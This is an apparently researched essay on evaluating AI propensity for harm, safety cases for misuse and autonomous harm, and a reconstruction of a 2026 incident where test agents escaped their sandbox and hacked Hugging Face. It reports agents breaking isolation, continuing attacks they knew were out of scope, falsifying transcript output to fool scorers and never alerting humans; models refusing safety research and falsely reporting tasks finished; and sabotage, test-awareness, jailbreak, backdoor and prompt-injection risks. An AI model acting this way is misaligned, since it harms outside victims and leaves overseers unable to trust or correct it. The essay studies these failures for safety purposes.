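|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
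| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might therefore have gone ahead. Capability results matter when interpreting propensity because a low rate is less reassuring if the model was merely unable to do the harm, and the obstacles that stopped GPT-5.5 would stop fewer models now.

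A rate of 0% also does not mean that the model will never attack. If the 300 runs of Opus 5.5 were independent, its true rate in these scenarios could be as high as about 1%. But the runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, so the upper limit is probably somewhat higher.

Järviniemi and colleagues chose scenarios that resembled a known failure and began after other approaches had failed, so the 60% for Mythos 5 is not the chance that it will attack somebody during an ordinary job. In AISI's original tests, where Mythos 5 had access to the real internet, it took unsanctioned actions of any kind in 21% of runs. The simulated rates are more useful for comparing models in the same scenarios, although the rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because that model usually ran out of working memory before reaching the turn limit.

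A propensity test can also look for a less dramatic shortcut. An evaluator could place a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and check whether the model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

Suppose a model violated a boundary unasked in 3% of test scenarios. That rate may still be high for an agent in constant use. If the agent encountered 20 such scenarios and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 46% chance of committing at least one violation. The seriousness of a violation would depend on what the agent did. Reading a stray file, for example, often does no damage.

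### Looking for sabotage of safety research

Sabotage is harder to score than a break-in, because a model can sabotage a task by doing it badly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. They cast each model as a research assistant inside an AI company and asked it to help monitor or change an AI model's behaviour. In some scenarios, the model being changed was the assistant itself, which gave it a possible motive for doing the job badly.

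Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the users and invented the output of the software tools. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the work requested, whether the assistant was changing itself, and whether it worked alone or with a user. A grading model then looked for sabotage, using a description of good and bad work for that scenario.

The grader flagged a few runs. People reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms, usually cases where the model had given a reasonable justification for imperfect work. Souly and colleagues therefore found no confirmed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, or GPT-5. But they had no confirmed cases to tune the grader on, so it's hard to know how many it would have missed. One remedy is to try a test on a model known to behave badly, as Anthropic has done in simulated cyberattacks with a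 model it deliberately trained to cheat.

Unprompted, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also often refused to help, especially with research meant to reduce a model's independence or its tendency to preserve itself. When working alone, they sometimes reported a task as finished without attempting it, and occasionally stopped refusing after two or three automatic reminders. An open refusal is much less dangerous than secret sabotage, because the researcher can give the work to someone else. Refusals could still slow safety research if laboratories came to depend on these models.

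The simulator also made it unclear how much of the conduct was unasked. Sonnet 4.5, which served as the simulator, had instructions to "get the target model to sneakily sabotage the task", and in ordinary research scenarios it sometimes rewrote a harmless request to make it more objectionable. Souly and colleagues removed the sabotage instruction for some runs. Such pressure helps find rare failures, but the more a simulated user invites misconduct, the less the result shows about what a model does unasked.

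Sonnet 4.5 could also rewind a conversation and try again if the tested model refused or suspected a test. Suppose a model voices suspicion in the first three of four attempts. The rate of suspicion is 100% if the evaluator counts suspicion in any attempt, 75% if the evaluator averages the attempts, and zero if only the last attempt counts. Souly and colleagues kept the three measures separate, and other evaluators would benefit from doing the same.

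### Models that suspect a test

Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere if the model knew it was being tested. Averaged over attempts, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but Souly and colleagues couldn't read its reasoning, so they were less likely to notice if it suspected a test.

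The researchers tried to make the simulation more realistic by copying the tools and usual behavior of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When they reran ordinary tasks from their own office in the simulator, the models could barely distinguish the results from real use. The best scored 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, because the tasks looked unusually sensitive. A more realistic simulator can't entirely fix this, because a company rarely gives an assistant an easy chance to ruin its safety research, and a model may reasonably treat one as suspicious.

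An evaluator gets little usable evidence from a model that often suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 runs of a test but voices this suspicion in 90% of them. Only 30 runs are free of voiced suspicion, and 30 runs without misconduct are compatible with a true misconduct rate as high as about 10%. The model might also have suspected a test in those 30 runs without writing it down. This may become harder to check, because several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

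A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic tries to measure whether test awareness affects behaviour by examining a model's internal states for signs of awareness connected to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such a connection in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems fair, since a reader would need to know the direction and size of the effect to correct a measured rate of misconduct.

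The same uncertainty affects the comparison by Järviniemi and colleagues. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs. The newer Claude models attacked far less, but they raised that possibility much more often. They may be safer or better at recognising the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to safer models.

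Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model thinks that the people and websites around it are fake, it may attack them because it sees no victim. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate might overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. But the attacks still exceeded its instructions, and models sometimes mistake real situations for fake ones. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often its models seemed to think that real internal work was a simulation. They recommend that evaluators count misconduct as important evidence even when the model said that nothing around it was real.

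## Writing the safety case for misuse and for autonomous harm

A developer has to decide whether a model's results in uplift studies and propensity tests are good enough to release it. The developer can justify the decision with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Misuse and unasked harm need separate arguments because the adversary in misuse is a person, whereas in unasked harm it may be the model.

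### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers wrote safety cases for dangerous systems long before AI. Shah and colleagues take their definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a given context. A case for a chatbot therefore doesn't carry over to the same model once a deployer gives it tools and a company's passwords. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal that AI developers write such cases and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

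Suppose a developer claims that beginners can't get a chatbot to write working malware. The *evidence* is that 20 testers each tried for 50 hours and failed. The *argument* is that this evidence supports the *claim* because the testers were more skilled than beginners, had as much reason to succeed, and attacked the version that customers will use. A critic can accept the evidence and reject the argument, perhaps because customers will spend far more than the testers' 1,000 hours trying. Developers break a large claim into smaller ones until they can test each one or at least ask an expert about it.

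Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety case. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to do the harm. Once the model has the skill, the developer needs a case based on protections.

### The misuse case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a case for an invented developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the risk above a set threshold. Three claims support it:

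- The assistant can raise the risk that much only by helping novices along one specified route.
- While the safeguards and procedures hold, this help keeps the risk below the threshold.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place.

Here, a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

Most of the evidence comes from a *red team*, people the developer pays to get past the safeguards. They work through a set of harmful requests, and graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). Banning the testers would waste their time, so the developer lets them continue and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long getting a new account takes.

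Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards mainly as a cost in time:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

Here $r$ is the number of requests the novice gets answered, $Q$ is the number the novice would make per day with an unprotected model, and $E(r)$ is the total time spent evading safeguards. The functions $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the chances of success after a given time without and with safeguards. If a novice needs 300 answers at five a day, they need 60 days with the unprotected model. If evading safeguards adds 90 days, they need 150 days to reach the same chance of success. The developer then estimates how many novices would persist that long, multiplies that number by the number of attempts and the damage each success would do, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

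A cruder version makes it easier to see which estimates matter:

$$\text{extra successful attacks per year} = a \times s \times \Delta p,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts, $s$ is the share that get past the safeguards, and $\Delta p$ is how much the model then adds to the chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people try each year, 2% get past the safeguards, and the model adds one percentage point. That gives 0.04 extra attacks a year, or one every 25 years. With no safeguards there would be two a year.

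Now suppose that once a year somebody publishes a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that defeats the safeguards for almost any request, and the developer takes 30 days to find and fix it. About 10% of attempts over the year now get help, and the expected number of extra attacks rises to 0.2 a year, or one every five years. Making the safeguards twice as hard to beat on ordinary days would reduce that number by only 9%, while halving the time to find and fix the breach would reduce it by 40%. In this example, evidence about the speed of response is more valuable than another round of red-teaming.

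The crude version overstates the danger from slow attacks, because an attacker who needs months gets only part of the help before the fix. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to pass the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so they considered a one-month response fast enough. They call the month arbitrary, and say it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. Cyberattacks by agents may be that fast. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace against AISI's simulated network, one operator could complete more than 40 successful attacks, one after another, in that month.

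Developers can also take much longer than a month to notice a failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are probably a smaller and more trustworthy group than the public, so the added risk may have been slight. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's reading of the document disclosing the lapse, says Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no more than "low". A developer that claims a 30-day response ought to show that it would have caught a gap like this one.

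### The autonomous-harm case

In the autonomous-harm case, the model is the possible adversary and people are the protection. The developer argues that the model can't do the harm or that it doesn't tend to, and may add that containment and monitoring would stop a model that tried. A rough formula for the first two arguments is

$$\text{serious harms per year} = n \times q \times c,$$

where $n$ is the number of occasions on which a harmful act would help the model reach some goal, $q$ is the chance that it tries, and $c$ is the chance that it succeeds.

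Suppose a developer's agents meet a million such occasions a year, try something seriously harmful on one in 100,000, and succeed in 1% of those tries. They would make ten tries a year and do serious harm once every ten years. But the developer can't confirm the rate of one in 100,000. Even 300 clean test runs are consistent with a rate of about 1%, which is 1,000 times higher. At that rate, the same agents would make 10,000 tries a year and do serious harm 100 times.

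If a test finds no misconduct, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of misconduct is roughly three divided by the number of runs. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 clean runs, all independent and realistic enough for the model to behave as it would in real use. The uncertainty about $q$ is much larger than all the other uncertainties.

This makes the inability argument attractive, because if $c$ is close to zero, $q$ hardly matters. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, cites the model's limited reliability on complex tasks to support the claim that it could not undermine its own alignment assessment. But the argument weakens as models improve. By August, Anthropic's models scored too close to the maximum on its best task-based tests of whether they could automate AI research for the tests to show what they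 couldn't do. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company kept its rating of that risk at "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

Another weakness of the formula is that it treats each occasion as independent, which may be reasonable for careless shortcuts but not for a persistent hidden goal. Would-be attackers are different people, but all copies of a model share the same training, so if one copy has a hidden goal, probably all of them do. It then makes more sense to estimate the chance that the model has such a goal, say 2%, and the chance that it would succeed in causing a catastrophe if it did, say 5%, and multiply them to get 0.1%. One confirmed case of the model concealing such a goal would push the 2% towards 100% and the product towards 5%, while fifty more clean tests might barely lower the product.

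| | Misuse case | Autonomous-harm case |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible adversary** | A person, usually a customer | The model |
| **Main estimates** | Attempts, share getting past safeguards, help the model adds, time to fix a breach | Occasions for harm, chance of trying, chance of succeeding |
| **Term that dominates the example** | Time to find and fix a breach | Chance that the model tries |
| **Evidence that would change the result most** | A breach that lasted for months, or a record of catching breaches within days | A confirmed attempt or hidden goal, or proof that the model lacks the skill |

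The two cases aren't fully independent. Clymer and colleagues have to assume that red-teamers saw the model behave as it will for customers. They set aside the worry about rare misalignment partly because their assistant "cannot cause large-scale harm autonomously". That assumption was sensible for a chatbot in 2025, but for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has rated Critical in cybersecurity, the developer would have to replace it with a full autonomous-harm case before the cyber misuse case would be valid.

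### Harms that neither case covers

A developer could write both cases well and still fail to cover an agent hijacked by instructions that an outsider planted in a web page. In the misuse case, the adversary is a customer who spends time getting round safeguards and may lose an account. The outsider has no account to lose, and a ban would punish the innocent user. The autonomous-harm case doesn't help much either, because propensity tests cover only harm that nobody asked for.

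The missing estimates are how many pages by strangers the agents read, how many of those pages hide instructions, and how often agents obey them. If the figures are a million pages a year, one page in 100,000, and 5% of the time, outsiders will hijack an agent about once every two years. Red-teaming the chat window doesn't measure how often agents obey instructions hidden in pages.

Someone can also tamper with the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor during training. The resulting harm looks like misalignment to the user, although a person chose it. Anthropic's August report gives this engineered misalignment its own term in the risk calculation. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post that works through the report, Anthropic rates the risk low because such tampering would be hard to hide and few people would have a motive. The post describes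 this argument as unsatisfying. The part about motive does seem weak, since a hostile government might badly want a backdoor in a widely used model.

The money-making agent shows a different gap. A filter for harmful requests won't catch it, because its user's request is harmless. A search for hidden goals won't find one either, because the agent breaks into accounts to do what the user asked. In July 2026 OpenAI described a long-running model that openly took a series of steps to circumvent a scanner. Each step could look acceptable alone, but nobody would have approved the outcome. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. A safety case therefore can't use evidence about single actions to support a claim about a job that takes hours.

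OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, partly closes this gap through its definition of "loss of control", which includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, whatever goal the model was pursuing. If the money-making agent stole, its conduct would meet this definition. However, the framework is about severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, and emptying a few hundred bank accounts would fall far below that threshold.

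Tests run without safeguards are the most awkward gap, because developers create it themselves. The misuse case doesn't cover them, because it depends on the filters being on and the evaluator isn't an attacker. The autonomous-harm case assumes that the model is contained, but OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models escaped during such tests in July 2026 and compromised another company's systems.

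Anthropic had three incidents in which models without cyber safeguards reached real systems through a misconfigured test environment. It concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. It also identified two alignment failures: the models, which had been told that everything was simulated, may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

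These tests raise both $n$ and $q$ in the formula, since evaluators run them thousands of times and the tasks reward persistence and getting around obstacles. A single configuration error can also expose every run at once. Anthropic admits that its big security effort earlier in the year missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. The gap remains after testing ends, because partners with access to Claude Mythos 5 also use it without cyber safeguards. In August, Anthropic was still working out what practices to ask of them.

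The sensible remedy is for the developer to write a separate safety case for the test itself, assuming that the filters are off and that the model may try to escape.

### Evidence that points both ways

A model's obedience to its instructions helps the autonomous-harm case but can weaken the misuse case. Continuing with the invented numbers, suppose new training makes the model ten times less likely to do harm unasked, which cuts autonomous harm from 0.1 incidents a year to 0.01. But the model also becomes easier to talk out of a refusal, so on ordinary days 10% of attackers get past the safeguards instead of 2%, and extra attacks rise from 0.2 to about 0.35 a year. If the two sorts of harm are equally bad, the total rises from 0.3 to 0.36 a year, but a developer who read only the autonomous-harm case would call the training a success.

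If filters outside the model are the main barrier to criminals, the developer can make the model more obedient without letting many more of them through. This depends heavily on the filters actually running.

Refusals can also strengthen one safety case and weaken the other. A model willing to refuse on principle may be harder to misuse, but one that resists its developer's attempts to change it is a problem for the autonomous-harm case. Souly and colleagues found that Claude models often refused to help with research meant to reduce a model's independence.

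Some findings weaken both safety cases, though not equally. Anthropic's February sabotage report mainly covered what its models might do without malicious human input. But according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), it also disclosed that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in certain computer-use tests. This is direct evidence against the misuse case. If a person requested the help, we learn little from it about $q$, the chance of harm nobody asked for. But the finding weakens any argument that the model's own values would hold it back, since they failed to do so in these tests.

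### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide the two

Anthropic divides its risk reports by threat. Until late 2025, it had applied its safety policy mostly to human misuse. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) then wrote a practice safety case for autonomous harm and rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on sabotage, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The August report keeps roughly this division and, as The Next Web notes, raises its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

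*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out the August argument. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, escaping from the company, and undermining decisions in a major government. It then separates misalignment it has already seen from severe misalignment it may have missed, and divides the severe kind into misalignment that appears in nearly all situations and misalignment that appears only in certain ones. For each kind, it considers roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the company is to stop it. Known misalignment certainly exists, so Anthropic argues that the harm from it would be small. For severe misalignment that would appear in nearly all situations, Anthropic mostly argues that it would have seen the problem by now.

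Much of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding misconduct from Anthropic's oversight. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a hidden harmful goal is 2% before monitoring, and months of monitoring find nothing. If monitoring would have caught such a goal 90% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the chance to 0.2%. If it would have caught the goal 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 1.6%, so the clean record is weak evidence that no such goal exists.

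Anthropic therefore needs evidence about concealment that doesn't come from the same monitoring. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview at least covers the right questions, with sections on whether the model can reason opaquely and keep secrets. The August report also came out before Anthropic had reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's misconduct at AISI, which were about the most relevant evidence available.

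Outside reviewers can find gaps that a developer has missed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that the February argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but did not, and urges it to do so next time.

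He approves of the report giving both the absolute risk and the marginal risk given that other developers' models exist. The marginal figure makes more sense for misuse, since an attacker can use a rival's model instead. But the absolute figure seems the better guide for autonomous harm, because a rival's misaligned model doesn't make Anthropic's any less likely to sabotage something.

OpenAI instead divides its safety work by stage. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) The paper describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities keep emerging and make rigorous safety arguments harder for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

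OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account, reports that a model and its safeguards need a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it effectively treats the model as the possible adversary. When employees start using the model for real work, the model gains access to the internet, internal messages and source code, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring. Public release adds some customers who want to do harm. At that stage, OpenAI also investigates after the fact, looking across accounts for signs of cyber or biological misuse and of misconduct by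 the model itself.

OpenAI's division by stage probably deals better with tests run without safeguards, because OpenAI has to state what protects people when the filters may be off. Anthropic's division by threat makes it easier to see which claim supports which conclusion, and so which one a new incident has weakened. A rule in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* would help with either approach. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it must write down why, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification "may no longer hold". Such a condition might be a public jailbreak that still works after a week for a misuse case, or a model passing a test that its predecessors failed for an autonomous-harm case based on inability.

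## Reconstructing who did what: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

If a model does harm despite its developer's safety case, investigators have to find out whose choices led to it. They can work in four steps:

1. Fix the timeline, using records from everyone involved.
2. List every human decision that made the harm possible.
3. List every choice the agents made that nobody had asked for.
4. Ask of each choice, human or not, whether the harm would have happened without it.

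In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave an outside account of what the agents did on the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

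### Fixing the timeline

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first but couldn't tell who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, draws on a log of more than 17,000 events. From the log, Hugging Face established that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but it couldn't identify the model that powered them. It suggested either a hosted model that somebody had jailbroken or a downloadable one without restrictions. Both guesses treated the model as an attacker's instrument. The log covered what the agents did on Hugging Face's machines, so Hugging Face couldn't determine from it what anybody had told the agents to do.

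OpenAI did not know who the attacker was either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later an alert flagged odd activity on OpenAI's own research network, and staff traced it to the hacking test. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found among the agents' files. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI conference talk, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack. OpenAI learned from this reply that the attackers were its own agents.

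Investigators also have to decide how far back to go. OpenAI's records show two months of warnings before the agents got out on 8 July, many of them involving a server that supplied agents with software packages. If investigators start their account on 8 July, the escape looks sudden.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training, whose task needed files it couldn't reach, tried to break into the package server |
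| 12 May | Another agent left a note on the server, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server; around this time, an OpenAI team noticed such activity |
| 26–27 June | Agents in the hacking test took administrator control of the server, and an alert reached OpenAI staff |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashed the server; OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing |
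| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI noticed the activity on its own network, connected it to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

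About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the July board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day, so nobody can tell how far the intrusion would otherwise have gone.

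### What people decided

OpenAI had assigned the agents hacking tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string, the "flag". Hugging Face was not part of the assignment, and the instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that an agent using any other method would fail.

OpenAI had also removed many of the safeguards that might have restrained the agents. It switched off its cyber filters, as is usual in a capability test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests ran without the system prompts, harness and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the tests, although it already used them on many training runs.

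Many of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI gave some agents enough budget to run for days, and agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up using the board.

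The research model's training matters too. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, partly while the earlier message board was up. Some training tasks rewarded cheating. In one, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. Nobody set out to teach this behavior, but people chose the training tasks and the rewards.

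Staff also received warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package server both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and it continued for another week, until the server crashed. OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the board or understand its importance, even though the June responders had seen it.

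The June advice looks terrible now, but it is easier to understand given that the test was supposed to produce hacking. Responders who found hacking may have taken it as a sign that the test was working. If so, they were in effect treating the agents as OpenAI's instruments after the agents had begun attacking something OpenAI had not told them to attack.

People outside OpenAI also contributed. Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed, and Hugging Face's systems had flaws that nobody had found. A customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put an application online without a login, and the agents used it as a base. A list of the human decisions involved would be incomplete if it covered only OpenAI's, though few people would blame the Modal customer for the intrusion.

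### What the agents chose

Nobody asked the agents to leave their isolated environment. On 9 July, two of them independently took control of the machines hosting their sandboxes, and one of the two got past OpenAI's network controls and reached the internet. Other agents had already reached the internet by a different route.

Nobody asked the agents to continue once they had the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and could have submitted it for full marks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they looked for a way to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents gained no points by attacking Hugging Face.

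Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A third hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation, although no person had given any.

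Other agents refused. One saw what was happening on the board, called it "clearly infrastructure hacking" and declined to take part. When an agent that had found some email credentials proposed writing to the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. The agents that refused had the same kind of assignment and saw the same board as those that attacked, so the circumstances made the attack likely but didn't force every agent to join.

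Refusals were rare, though. Of 533 agents that were on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. The higher figure is a better guide to how these models behave among misbehaving agents, because the lower one mostly reflects how often they ended up in such a group.

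None of the agents alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it, which is partly a fault in OpenAI's test setup.

The agents also developed ways to make their transcripts show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain output falsified in this way. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. Agents also tried to delete earlier entries, apparently without success.

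In a passage mainly about training, OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified output in the transcripts it gave to Wijk and colleagues, unless its monitors use different logs or the statement doesn't cover July.

### Answers or scoring

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first account, on 21 July, that the models broke in "to obtain test solutions" and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Wijk and colleagues, however, found that the agents' main motive was to understand the scoring. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. It identified scoring as the primary motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or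 records for about 30.

OpenAI's first account therefore had some basis but was incomplete. The two motives also overlap, since an agent might read another's attempt for an answer to copy or for evidence of how the scorer treated it. Some agents had no clear plan and were looking for anything that might help the others.

The agents' motive changes which human decisions look important. Keeping solutions off the internet might have protected Hugging Face if the agents had mainly wanted answers, but most already believed they could calculate the flag. If OpenAI had told them it would check only the flag, they would probably have submitted it and left Hugging Face alone, though the test results would have been worthless. A better remedy would be to let agents report, without penalty, that a task is impossible, and OpenAI says it is now expanding training that rewards this.

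### Whether it would have happened anyway

The last step is to remove each choice in turn and estimate what would have happened without it. The estimates below are judgments, some much firmer than others.

| Choice | Made by | Would the intrusion have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a hacking test with filters off | OpenAI | Almost certainly not |
| Including tasks that could not be solved | OpenAI, unintentionally | Probably not on this scale |
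| Omitting the usual prompts and harness | OpenAI | Much less likely |
| Leaving chain-of-thought monitors off | OpenAI | Probably not, if staff had acted on the alert |
| Letting the run continue on 27 June | OpenAI staff | Perhaps, after a delay |
| Breaking isolation | Agents | No |
| Sharing discoveries on the board | Agents | Perhaps, but on a smaller scale |
| Continuing after recognising that the attack was out of scope | Agents | No, if nearly all had stopped |
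| Altering their own records | Agents | Yes |

In early July, OpenAI paused a number of evaluations, rebuilt the package server and fixed the known weakness. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have achieved little more than this pause did, unless somebody had also asked why agents kept trying to get out.

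OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The incident is a favourable test of that monitoring, because OpenAI studied it before improving the monitors' ability to catch this kind of conduct. An alert also would not prevent a break-in if the people who received it let the run continue, as staff did in June.

In a new test, OpenAI also found that its product harness and system prompts can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside its task. If the 700 attacking agents had decided independently, a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven. Seven might still have been enough to break in, since a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face. But most of the 700 joined only after others had made progress, so with fewer agents looking, perhaps none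 would have found a way in.

It is hard to judge one agent's responsibility by asking what would have happened if it had acted differently. If the agent that broke out on 9 July had stopped, another might well have broken out instead. Hardly any single agent was necessary to the attack, although it could not have happened without agents. It makes more sense to ask what would have happened if no agent, or only a few, had made a given kind of choice.

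Altering records is the only item in the table that did not help cause the break-in. It still belongs in the reconstruction, because agents that can falsify output can mislead investigators. Agents altered records to try to fool the scorer, and trying to fool it also led agents towards Hugging Face.

### How far to trust the evidence

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. They had about 80 transcripts at first and later about 285, which OpenAI estimated held only about 30% of the relevant activity. They made one of the most serious findings, that agents had falsified some of the output, only on the last visit, when they received a much fuller set.

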